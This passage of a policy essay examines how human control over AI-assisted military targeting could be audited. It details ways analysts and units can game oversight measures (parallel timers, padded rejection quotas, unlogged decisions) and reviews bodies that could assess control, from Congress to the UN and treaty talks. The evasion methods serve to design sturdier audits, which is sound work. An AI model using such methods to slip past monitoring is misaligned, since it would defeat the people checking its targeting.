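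A minimum review time is easy to beat if the software lets analysts open several files at once. With a 15-minute minimum, an analyst can open 20 files, let the timers run together and then approve them all. The log shows 15 minutes for each target, but the analyst had an average of at most 45 seconds for each. Counting only the time a file spends at the front of the screen would stop this, but the analyst could still look at a phone while the timer runs.

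A unit that must reject 10% of recommendations can meet the quota by rejecting duplicates, targets another unit has already destroyed, and other cases nobody wanted to strike. It can also set the software to produce worse recommendations. If analysts have been approving all 900 recommendations on a list, an officer can lower the program's threshold until it adds 100 implausible ones. The analysts can then reject those 100 and report a 10% rejection rate while approving the same 900 targets as before.

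Analysts who must write justifications may copy old ones. An auditor can search for identical sentences, but a language model can now word each justification differently. It would be better to require a detail that the analyst could learn only by opening the image, although software that reads images could supply that too.

A commander can also approve a whole category of targets in advance, such as every truck of a certain type on a certain road at night. That order can then be logged as the human approval for each strike. Missile defences depend on such orders, and a commander may think hard about a narrow category, so this isn't always an evasion. But the approval is meaningless when the category is so broad that the commander couldn't have foreseen what it would include. The reported general approval of Lavender's list covered thousands of people whom no commander had considered individually.

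The hardest evasion to detect is moving the real decision to a stage that nobody logs. If auditors examine every "approval", a unit can decide earlier, when someone sets a threshold or adds a name to a database, and make the logged approval a formality. Calling the earlier step "data maintenance" may be enough to keep it out of the audit. An auditor would need to ask when anyone last removed a target after that step, and why.

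Finally, an army can meet a rule that every attack must have a responsible person just by recording a name. It could name a lieutenant who has the authority to refuse targets but works under a colonel who expects the target list to be finished by six o'clock. The auditor should check whether anyone in that post has refused a target, and what happened to them afterwards.

### Lies and shortcuts

Someone who deletes a warning from a file after a bad strike is trying to deceive investigators. An analyst who has 200 files to check and time for 60 may tick "imagery reviewed" on all of them to get through the shift. Both records are false, but punishment is appropriate only in the first case. If the army punishes the analyst but doesn't reduce the workload, the next analyst will probably do the same.

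The American army has documented a great deal of the second kind. For *Lying to Ourselves*, a US Army War College study, Wong and Gerras (2015) spoke with scores of officers about the reports they sent to headquarters. The officers usually began by denying they had ever reported anything false, but after about 20 minutes most conversations turned to "fudging" and "checking the box". The underlying problem was a shortage of time. In 2002 Wong had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Commanders could rarely admit to missing any of it, so some of the reports had to be false.

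One captain described a squad of nine whose smartest member took an online course nine times, once in each soldier's name, so that every soldier got a certificate. A command that counts certificates to show that its analysts understand their targeting software could likewise end up counting analysts who never took the course.

The habit continued in war zones. Units in Iraq and Afghanistan had to produce an illustrated slide, called a storyboard, after every contact with the enemy. A captain who had four hours between missions began pasting in old storyboards from similar incidents. According to a senior officer, some people stopped reporting enemy contact to avoid the paperwork. Another officer said that some companies returned fire without an accurate location for whoever was shooting at them, and that others in the battalion knew and kept quiet. Demanding reporting requirements can therefore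 leave an auditor with inaccurate records of some events and no record of others.

Wong and Gerras explain this through "ethical fading", in which a person stops seeing a choice as a moral one. Someone who signs enough meaningless forms no longer feels that a signature is a promise. Distance also makes false reporting easier. Most officers would be uncomfortable telling a superior to his face that training had taken place when it hadn't, but less uncomfortable ticking a box on a checklist. The study has no figures for how often any of this happened, and its officers were not a random sample. However, Pentagon staff who received the reports also said they didn't trust the data, and they had little reason to make that up.

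The officers were more careful with some reports than others. They said requests to evacuate casualties were prompt and accurate because everyone knew what they were for. An army would probably get more honest records from analysts if it asked for fewer and showed how it used each one.

An auditor can look for patterns in a unit's empty justifications that suggest their cause. If they appear mainly in busy weeks, the likely cause is workload. If they cluster around strikes that later drew complaints, someone may be hiding something.

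### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers who stand ready to launch nuclear missiles cheated on monthly tests of their procedures, with mixed motives. The pass mark was 90%, but in some cases their superiors promoted people on scores alone, so officers felt they needed 100%. Four of them passed answers to colleagues, partly by text message. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) reports that the inquiry eventually implicated 100 officers, including some who had only known about the cheating. The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014).

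The cheating was deliberate, but the people who did it were fit for the job. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ordered the inquiry, said that none of them had needed the answers to pass. They cheated to turn a good score into a perfect one. This also made the test useless to their commanders, because it no longer showed who needed more training in what.

By the time of the main report, investigators had reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. Nine leaders lost their posts and the wing commander resigned, although the Air Force found that none of them had taken part. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that investigators blamed the leaders for sending mixed messages by demanding perfection while tacitly condoning rule-bending.

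The cheating had probably gone on from November 2011 to November 2013, and no check on the tests uncovered it. Agents came across test material while searching officers' phones in a drug case. According to Newstalk KGVO, the report said the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden. Seeded tests of targeting analysts could fail in the same way if colleagues warned each other which cases were planted.

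### Body counts in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, American commanders had no front line to measure progress by, so they counted enemy dead. The count affected officers' careers, and units had strong reasons to report a high one. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed other army generals who had commanded there. In *The War Managers* (1977), he reported that only 2% thought the body count was a valid measure of progress, and about 60% said units often inflated it.

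Soldiers could raise the body count by inventing bodies or by recording dead civilians as enemy fighters. A body-count target could also encourage them to kill more people. Between December 1968 and May 1969, during Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. The division explained that it had killed many of the fighters at night or from the air, and that many guerrillas carried no weapon of their own. Both points may have been partly true, but an internal Army assessment later concluded that the operation might have killed between 5,000 and 7,000 civilians.

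Wong and Gerras cite a 1970 study in which a captain said that officers had to lie, cheat and steal to meet "the statistical requirements". Auditors who look at results instead of review times and notes may face the same problems. The body count, for example, measured results, but the units that benefited from it did the counting.

### A hand on the wheel

For years, Tesla's Autopilot checked whether the driver was paying attention mainly by measuring torque, the small turning force that a hand exerts on the steering wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it gave a visual warning and then an audible one.

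In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and into a damaged crash barrier, killing the driver. A game was active on his phone. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that the car detected torque on the steering wheel for 57% of the last minute before the crash and gave no warning to hold the wheel in the last 15 minutes. At the time, Autopilot's settings allowed up to three minutes without hands on the wheel in some conditions. The NTSB called torque an "ineffective surrogate measure of driver engagement", because driving depends mostly on the eyes.

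Drivers could satisfy the sensor without trying to deceive it. Two months earlier, another Tesla on Autopilot had run into a parked fire engine in Culver City. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the driver said he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel while his hand rested on his knee and touched the wheel.

Other drivers did set out to fool it. A company sold the Autopilot Buddy, a weight that clipped to the steering wheel, as a "nag reduction device". NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) announced that the road safety regulator had ordered the company to stop.

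NHTSA later tested the measure against crash data. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially suspected of being in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the 211, investigators could work out how long the danger would have been visible to an attentive driver.

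| Time the danger was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to see the obstacle. Drivers crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's criteria for engagement. These cases show that a driver could satisfy the sensor without watching the road. Because all of them are crashes, they can't show how many of the drivers who satisfied the sensor were attentive.

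Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and added controls and alerts through a software update, though it disagreed with the analysis by the regulator, NHTSA. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, then covered the camera inside an updated car and rested one hand on the wheel. Quartz reports that the car gave no warning to pay attention. NHTSA also ran tests with the camera obscured and found no difference between cars before and after the update in when warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

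The camera now follows the driver's eyes and head, but some drivers evade that too. *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026), a Russian report on an NBC investigation, describes at least 43 videos of drivers asleep or distracted, 17 of them published this year. Some drivers wear sunglasses, and others cover the camera with a photograph of themselves or a doll's head. One man who admitted to sleeping in his Tesla explained that the system had got better. A targeting analyst whose software is nearly always right could reason the same way.

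### Testing the defences

Using several measures helps only if a person needs different tricks to satisfy them. Suppose a careless analyst can fake each of three checks 80% of the time. If each check needs its own trick, the analyst passes all three about 51% of the time. If waiting with the file open satisfies all of them, the figure stays at 80%, and combining them into one score makes it no harder to fake. The best combinations use records from different people. In the Mekong Delta, the small number of captured weapons cast doubt on the body count because nobody was judging units mainly by the weapons they captured. If commanders had then rewarded units for captured weapons, the units would have had a reason to plant them.

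Wong and Gerras recommend sampling or auditing in place of many routine signatures. Sampling target approvals could also save time. A five-minute note on each of 1,000 targets takes 83 hours to write. An examiner could instead choose 40 approvals at random and spend half an hour on each, asking the analyst the next day what the image showed and why the target was lawful. This would take the examiner 20 hours, and if a quarter of approvals were careless, the sample would contain about ten of them. An analyst can't prepare for the questions without examining nearly every file. Someone who handles a hundred cases a day may honestly forget one, so the examiner should let the analyst see the original file again, but not the software's recommendation.

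Unannounced checks also help. When the Malmstrom scandal broke, the head of US Strategic Command ordered the entire missile force to take another test by the end of the following day, which left little time to share answers. But an unannounced check surprises people only until they learn what it looks for. It can also be unfair, because nobody should lose a career for breaking a standard they didn't know existed. An army can avoid this unfairness by publishing the duty, such as opening the latest image, while keeping secret which cases it will check and when.

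NHTSA found its strongest evidence against steering-wheel torque as a measure of driver engagement by comparing it with outcomes. This worked partly because cars store data and investigators can examine the wrecks. After an air strike, the unit that fired may also classify the dead, as happened in Vietnam, so the comparison is meaningful only if someone outside that unit counts them.

People inside a unit often know first when its records are false. At Malmstrom, some officers knew about the cheating and said nothing. At about the same time, a sailor told his superiors that someone had offered him the answers to a written test, and the Navy suspended 30 senior instructors who trained nuclear reactor crews. An army can encourage such reports by protecting the people who make them from dismissal or a bad evaluation. It also has to protect people who report their own shortfalls. One officer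 told Wong and Gerras that a commander who truthfully reports 85% looks like a failure when all the others claim 100%. Wong and Gerras recommend that leaders accept the 85%. Laws against retaliation won't help much if promotion boards still favor commanders who falsely report 100%.

Independent analysts can try to defeat a measure before anyone relies on it, as Consumer Reports did with the updated Tesla. An army could give an outside analyst a normal list of targets and ask them to pass every check without examining any of the targets. If the analyst succeeds, the army shouldn't use those checks as proof of scrutiny. This test is inexpensive, and the army can learn from it without waiting for a wrongful attack. Some of the unit's own staff should take part, because outsiders will miss tricks that only the staff would think of.

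### Is a weak measure better than none?

Making a measure a target may improve behaviour even while the measure loses value as evidence. Requiring notes might make some careless analysts look at the file, since that is the easiest way to find something to write. If the share of careful reviews rises from 50% to 60%, fewer people die by mistake, even though an auditor still learns little from any one note. Faking also leaves traces that make misconduct harder to excuse. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel can't claim a momentary loss of concentration, and an officer who signs a false statement may commit an offence where a careless one would not. These are good reasons to keep minimum times and compulsory records.

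Better review figures can do harm if they lead commanders to use a system more. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch 40 of the errors. A new rule helps them catch 50, so 50 errors get through instead of 60. If commanders then decide, because of the improved figures, that the system is safe enough to handle 1,500 recommendations, 150 will be wrong and 75 will get through. That is more than before the rule, even though reviewers now catch a larger share of the errors. This outcome depends on how commanders and parliaments use the numbers, so a force shouldn't be able to expand its target lists on the grounds that its analysts waited long enough before approving recommendations.

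The numbers can also shift blame onto the operator, who becomes what the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

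For example, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. The NTSB listed inadequate measures against operator complacency among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver deserved some of the blame for neglecting the job, but Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a machine that rarely needed help, which people are known to do badly.

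Tesla took a similar position after the Mountain View crash, telling the NTSB that the driver alone was responsible for choosing when to use Autopilot. The NTSB answered that a system that relies on drivers always paying attention will fail, because it is foreseeable that some won't. An army could use an engagement record as Tesla used the driver's duty to pay attention. If the log shows that an analyst had the full 15 minutes and ticked every box, a wrongful strike looks like the analyst's fault. Investigators who use such a log against an analyst should have to establish from the same records how many other files were waiting, what the screen showed, and how superiors had treated earlier refusals.

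## Who could assess control independently?

An investigator who works for an army may hesitate to ask how a colonel treated the analysts who refused targets. An outsider can ask, but the army can decline to answer. Five tests help to show where a possible assessor is weak:

- Legal mandate: a law or agreement entitles the body to examine the attack.
- Access: it can obtain the logs, target file and screen recordings, and can question the people involved.
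- Technical skill: its staff can interpret those records, for example by rerunning the software on the original image.
- Independence: the force under assessment can't choose, pay or dismiss its members.
- Power: it can publish its findings or make the force respond to them.

| Body | Mandate | Access | Skill | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Broad, but the defence secretary can block sensitive inquiries | Strong | Strong | Partial | Publishes; cannot order changes |
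| Committee of Congress | Broad | Strong if the majority agrees to use it | Varies | From the force, but not from party loyalty | Can publish and withhold money |
| Dutch Hawija commission | Ministerial decree | Files from the ministry; voluntary interviews | Included a retired air force officer | Mostly | Published; parliament pressed for answers |
| National court | Needs a case it can hear | Can order evidence, within secrecy rules | Hires experts | Strong | Binding ruling |
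| United Nations (UN) mission | UN resolution | Witnesses and public sources | Strong on law | Strong | Publishes; cannot compel |
| International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission | Usually needs consent | What the parties allow | Strong | Strong | The parties control publication |
| International Criminal Court | Limited by territory and nationality | Depends on states | Strong | Strong | Can convict individuals |
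| European Court of Human Rights | European convention only | Can draw conclusions from a refusal | Relies on others' evidence | Strong | Binding ruling |
| Red Cross | Geneva Conventions | Often good, in confidence | Strong on the law of war | Strong | Normally stays silent |
| Software contractor | Its contract | May hold logs | Strong | Weak | Usually needs the customer's permission |
| Bellingcat, Airwars | None | Public sources and witnesses | Strong on images and casualties | Strong | Publish freely; cannot compel |

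### What Congress learned about Minab

On 12 March 2026, 12 days after the school strike at Minab, about 120 House Democrats wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. They asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes their follow-up question: "If so, did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026) reports that 46 Democratic senators had sent a similar letter the day before.

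Hegseth had already said that the matter was under investigation and that the Pentagon does not deliberately target schools. In May, Admiral Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. More than two dozen senators demanded the findings in July, and a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By mid-October, seven months after the House letter, the Pentagon still had "no updates to announce", according to The Straits Times.

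Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, but the majority party controls that power and the letters came from the minority. Congress can also withhold money, and in June senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The Senate's draft defence bill, like the House's, would also seek to force the report's release.

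The Pentagon could also have easily answered the question in the House letter without revealing much. If an analyst had ticked a box marked "verified", it could truthfully have said yes. A better request would have been for the log of who last opened an image of the building, the date of that image, and what the person wrote about it.

Lawmakers are also losing other sources of information. Terrill (2026) writes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon has ended public reports from its independent weapons testing office. Sputnik's *Pentagon Limits Congressional Oversight of Iran War* (2026), which relays American media, says that Hegseth restricted lawmakers' trips to the Middle East and that officials limited what they told government watchdogs. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in embarrassing the Pentagon, so these claims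 should be checked against the original reporting.

The Pentagon's inspector general has the staff and security clearances to examine a targeting decision. But the law lets the defence secretary stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is told. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

### The Dutch commission on Hawija

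On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed warehouses in Hawija, Iraq, where Islamic State was making car bombs. Explosives stored inside blew up and killed at least 70 civilians. *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), the summary of an American investigation, counts 136 destroyed buildings and concludes that the attack probably killed civilians but was lawful. The Dutch public learned only in 2019 that Dutch aircraft had carried out the attack.

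The government appointed a commission in November 2020, after a unanimous vote in parliament. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), chaired by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager, had to find out how the attack came to kill civilians and draw lessons from it. It published its report in January 2025.

The commission did judge the quality of decisions. It found that Dutch officers had acted carefully when they moved the attack from 9 p.m. to midnight. It concluded that the American commander knew how limited the intelligence was and how close people lived to the target, but took the risk because he considered the target so important.

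Its criticism of Dutch staffing shows how authority can exist without the means to use it. A Dutch officer at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar held a "red card", the right to refuse a strike by Dutch aircraft. But the Netherlands had posted neither an intelligence officer nor a legal adviser there to assess such strikes, although the Americans had told the Dutch what staff they needed. An auditor who checked only whether the Netherlands had a veto would have missed this gap. The commission said the Netherlands had not thought the staffing through sufficiently and had knowingly taken a risk.

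### What the commission could not get

The Dutch defence minister had already asked the United States to share its full investigations of the attack with parliament, publicly or in confidence. In April 2020, the Netherlands Ministry of Defence told parliament that the Americans had refused, saying that only people with the right security clearance could see the classified documents. Dutch prosecutors had received the American investigations, along with the target file and the video of the attack. The commission, formed later that year, discusses these documents in its report, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Antwoorden op feitelijke vragen over de Reactie Commissie Sorgdrager F-16 videobeelden Hawija* (2025). But the commission had no power to make American officers testify or to demand the raw intelligence behind the target.

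That intelligence matters because the main failure was that nobody had noticed how much explosive the warehouses held. The released version of the American *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* is heavily redacted. According to one visible line, the CIA agreed the site was probably linked to Islamic State but noted possible harm to "the adjacent residential neighborhood". An assessor would want to know who read that line and what they did about it. In a coalition, the answer may be split between two countries' files, and a national commission can demand files from at most one of them.

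The commission also had trouble getting evidence from its own government. The ministry told it that an F-16's video from the morning after the attack had been overwritten. In March 2025, two months after the report came out, a newspaper questioned this account. Three days later, the minister telephoned Sorgdrager to say that staff had found the video at Leeuwarden air base. It showed damage well beyond the warehouses, including in nearby residential areas. The commission reopened its inquiry and reported in an addendum that it had asked for the video for years and that the ministry had given it a filtered version of the mission archive (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026).

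By then the commission had destroyed its interview records, as its rules required four weeks after publication, so it had to rely on its earlier analysis of them. Such a rule may help witnesses speak freely, but it also makes their statements harder to test against evidence that turns up later. A sealed archive with a long retention period would protect witnesses nearly as well.

The video was mainly evidence of what the ministry could have known after the attack, so its absence did less damage to the findings on the original decision. But the video only came out through a leak to a newspaper. A commission that can't search the archives itself has to trust the ministry's account of what they contain. In Britain, the chair of an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can order people to produce documents, and deliberately destroying relevant ones is a crime.

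Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) describes the government's response to the Dutch report, a March 2025 letter with detailed commitments. According to NL Times, the minister promised to tell parliament within a week of any suspicion of civilian deaths, but said that the Netherlands would still depend on other countries for some information. Future Dutch commissions may therefore face the same gap.

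### A colonel's decision in court

Courts can examine a commander's judgement closely when good recordings exist. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The bombs killed dozens of people, including civilians. German prosecutors closed the criminal case in 2010 because they accepted that Klein had believed only insurgents were at the tankers.

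Investigators had infrared video from the aircraft and recordings of the radio traffic with the pilots, as well as Klein's own account. The recordings included evidence against Klein's judgement, since the pilots had offered to fly low over the crowd as a warning and his controller had declined. The German parliament's defence committee also held a public inquiry and had the power to summon witnesses. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Hanan v. Germany* that Germany had investigated adequately.

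Many attacks never reach such a court, so it may never use its powers to obtain evidence. In 2010 an American appeals court dismissed a claim over the 1998 missile strike on a medicine factory in Sudan because it regarded the decision to attack as a political matter that judges should not review.

### United Nations investigators

UN fact-finding missions don't need the attacker's permission to begin work. The mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate the Iranian government, also examined the American strikes of February 2026. It concluded that the school building at Minab was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

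The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also made a finding about the decision. In the mission's view, the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The mission said the Americans had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there.

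The American press gave a different account, in which an old database entry wrongly labelled the school as military. Both errors may have contributed. The target file would show which one the approving officer relied on, but the mission did not have it, so the mission's finding about where the missile was aimed is better supported than its finding about what anyone knew.

The United States rejected the report, saying it gave no credibility to findings from a council it had left. The mission could publish despite that objection but could not make the Pentagon respond to its evidence.

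### The commission that waited 26 years

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission seems better suited to the task. Article 90 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions provides for 15 independent experts to investigate serious violations of the law of war. The commission has existed since 1991, but it needs consent for each investigation unless the states involved have already accepted its authority. It can publish its findings only if all the parties ask it to.

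After the American attack on the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, Médecins Sans Frontières called for the commission to investigate. The commission offered its services, but the American and Afghan governments did not agree.

The commission's only deployment came in 2017, after an explosion in eastern Ukraine killed a paramedic in a patrol of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE asked the commission to lead a forensic inquiry. The experts concluded that the patrol's vehicle had probably hit an anti-tank mine and that nobody had specifically targeted the OSCE. They still considered the mine a violation, because civilians used the road.

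The inquiry worked because the organisation that had suffered the attack asked for it and supplied much of the evidence. It had to establish what had exploded, but not who was to blame. Investigating a targeting decision would require far more from the force that made it, including files it has never shown to a foreigner.

### The MH17 rulings

In 2025 two international bodies ruled on the shootdown of flight MH17 without Russia's cooperation. On 12 May the Council of the UN aviation agency, ICAO, found that Russia had broken the Chicago Convention's rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Russia had withdrawn from the case the year before, and later appealed the decision to the International Court of Justice. The Council consists of 36 states, so its decisions are partly political. But it had a fairly narrow issue to decide and did not need to know what the missile's crew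 had been thinking.

The European Court of Human Rights came closer to judging human control in its ruling of 9 July. It found that the crew had most likely fired on purpose in the mistaken belief that the airliner was a military aircraft. The judges held Russia responsible for both its own forces and the separatists it supported, so they did not need to decide who had fired. They also found that Russia had failed to take measures that would have allowed military targets to be identified accurately.

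Russia had taken no part in that stage of the case, but the court can draw conclusions from a state's failure to supply evidence. It also had the results of years of work by Dutch and international investigators. Withholding evidence did not protect Russia, and the Amsterdam court treated Uber somewhat similarly when the company could not show what its reviewers had done.

The judges could assess Russia's precautions because a state has a duty to take them and should be able to show that it did. They could not establish what was on the launcher's screen or whether someone in the crew had raised a doubt. Many other victims could not use this court, because it covers only states bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judges have also taken different views on whether the convention protects people whom a state bombs in territory it doesn't control.

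### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals, so it could judge a person's decision. Its prosecutors can interview insiders, obtain intercepted messages and ask for arrests, but they have no police and depend on states for most military records. A state can resist disclosure on national security grounds.

The International Criminal Court could not easily hear a case about Minab. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, and the United States could veto a referral by the UN Security Council. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but the court could then also investigate other crimes on Iranian territory.

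The court's rules also normally require intent and knowledge. The recklessness that the UN mission described at Minab might not meet that standard, and simple carelessness almost certainly would not. An analyst who approved a target without looking could therefore be acquitted, and the acquittal would not mean that the analyst had exercised control.

### Why the Red Cross is not an auditor

The International Committee of the Red Cross can often speak to commanders and visit prisoners when others can't, because it promises to keep what it learns confidential. It tells the armed force privately what it thinks went wrong. It may speak publicly about major, repeated violations if private appeals have failed and publicity would help the victims, but it rarely does. International criminal courts have recognised that its staff need not testify.

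A commander might admit to a Red Cross delegate that analysts have stopped reading the files, and the two could discuss how to fix it. If the delegate then published the admission, other commanders would stop talking, and the Red Cross might no longer be allowed to visit prisoners. An auditor, however, needs to tell parliament or other states whether the force passed. The Red Cross can therefore help improve control, but its silence can't count as approval.

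### What the contractors hold

The company that builds targeting software may know more about a recommendation than the officer who approved it, because it may hold software versions, settings, error reports and, depending on who runs the servers, logs of what users opened. Evidence can also be spread among several suppliers. For example, Common Dreams, citing NBC News, reports that Palantir's software relies partly on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

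In their letter about Minab, House members asked Hegseth, but not Palantir, which Palantir tools the military had used. A court or committee could also demand records from the company. Secrecy would still be a problem, since the records may be classified and the government can object to their release, but investigators could compare the company's records with the military's instead of trusting one set.

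A contractor should not interpret its own logs. Palantir's statement that nothing showed its software to be at fault at Minab may be right, but the company would have a commercial reason to say so even if it were wrong. It also depends on Pentagon contracts, and blaming the staff would mean contradicting a major customer.

A supplier can learn something about how a customer uses its services without opening the customer's files. In 2025 The Guardian reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, found support for parts of the report and ended some services to the Israeli defence ministry. It said it had not looked at the ministry's content. Such records can show that an army used a service heavily, but not whether anyone examined a particular target.

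Governments could write better access into contracts by requiring the company to keep logs for a fixed number of years, send sealed copies to an independent custodian and help investigators rerun an old version of the software. Without these terms, the evidence may disappear when the company updates its product or loses the contract.

### Investigators without access

Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, traced the MH17 launcher to the Russian brigade well before the official investigators announced the same finding. Airwars compares local reports of deaths with military statements. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and its partners interviewed 119 people directly affected by the Hawija strike and recorded at least 85 deaths, more than the commission's minimum of 70.

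These groups can sometimes establish what information was available before an attack, as well as its result. Amnesty International's satellite analysis of the wall at Minab, which Livingstone cites, and the school's public website show that a careful analyst could have found the school. This evidence doesn't show whether anyone looked.

### Who could judge the decision?

To judge the quality of a decision, a body needs access to the records made at the time and to the people who made the decision. Inspectors general, national courts and inquiries with legal powers can get both, although governments can obstruct them. A parliamentary committee can too, when its majority wants to. The Hawija commission got both for the Dutch part of the attack and, less completely, for the American part. The International Criminal Court could assess decisions if states handed over the evidence.

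UN missions, the fact-finding commission and private investigators can usually judge only the result of an attack and what the attacker could have known. The European Court of Human Rights can also judge whether a state took proper precautions. Contractors may supply evidence to any of these bodies. The Red Cross may form a sound opinion of a decision, but the public never hears that opinion.

A standing national body would have advantages over a commission formed years after an attack. Britain already has such a body for surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads inspectors who examine the intelligence agencies' secret records and ordinary warrants as well as the cases that went wrong. The agencies must give the inspectors access to their systems. The commissioner publishes an annual report, but the prime minister can remove sensitive passages.

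The commissioner does not oversee military strikes, but a similar body could review a random sample of target approvals while the logs still exist and the analysts remember their decisions. It would need technical staff who don't expect to return to the armed forces, and the right to tell parliament when the ministry withholds a file. Foreign governments would still have reason to doubt a national inspector's findings, so some experts want a treaty organisation to check the records.

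## Could a treaty verify human control?

States would need a treaty before they could set up a treaty organisation, and after more than a decade of talks in Geneva they still haven't agreed to negotiate a binding one. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states and protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They work by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

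On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate".

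### What the experts agreed in September

The expert group had already agreed on a set of elements for such an instrument on the night of 4 September. Delegates described the result the following week, in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (an automatic transcript, not an official record). The table compares their descriptions, and the changes made in the final days, with an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

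| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Needed to comply with the law | Kept |
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition dropped |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States to refrain | Removed on 3 September |
| Weapons that change their own mission limits | Significant changes need a human | Dropped |
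| Legal review after a weapon is modified | Recommended | Dropped |
| Investigating incidents | "Effective internal mechanisms" required | Cut back on 3 September |
| Keeping logs, admitting inspectors | No duty | No delegate reported one |

In the English interpretation, France was the only delegate to list "verification measures" among the contents. The French word *contrôle* can mean control or verification, so France probably meant measures of human control.

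Even the December draft asked states to investigate only themselves. In the week of the agreement, Ukraine argued that the duty to investigate was not purely a state's internal business, and Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). But the next day the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that he had reduced the paragraph to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", as the United Nations transcript records.

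Brazil, Mexico, Cuba, Norway and Ireland regretted that the agreed text did not mention traceability. Brazil said every earlier version had included it, but the December draft did not. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers had complained about the omission in January. Ireland said the June draft included it, so traceability was restored and then removed again.

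Restoring the word "traceable" might help inspectors less than its supporters hope. Britain told the group that the word generally refers to reconstructing an AI system's data and decision logic, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. By that definition, a state could have a fully traceable weapon and no record of who launched it. A treaty meant to produce evidence of human control should list the records it requires, such as the order, when it was given and who gave it.

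Governments disagree widely on who should decide what counts as human control. Russia considers human control important but would let each state choose its forms and methods. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that nothing in the text requires states to maintain constant direct human control or to share source code and training data. Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the text had lost important paragraphs. The United States wants states to exchange information voluntarily about how they apply the law to these weapons, and India made a similar suggestion. Such an exchange is probably the most that states will achieve on verification in the next two years, because no state would have to reveal anything it did not want to.

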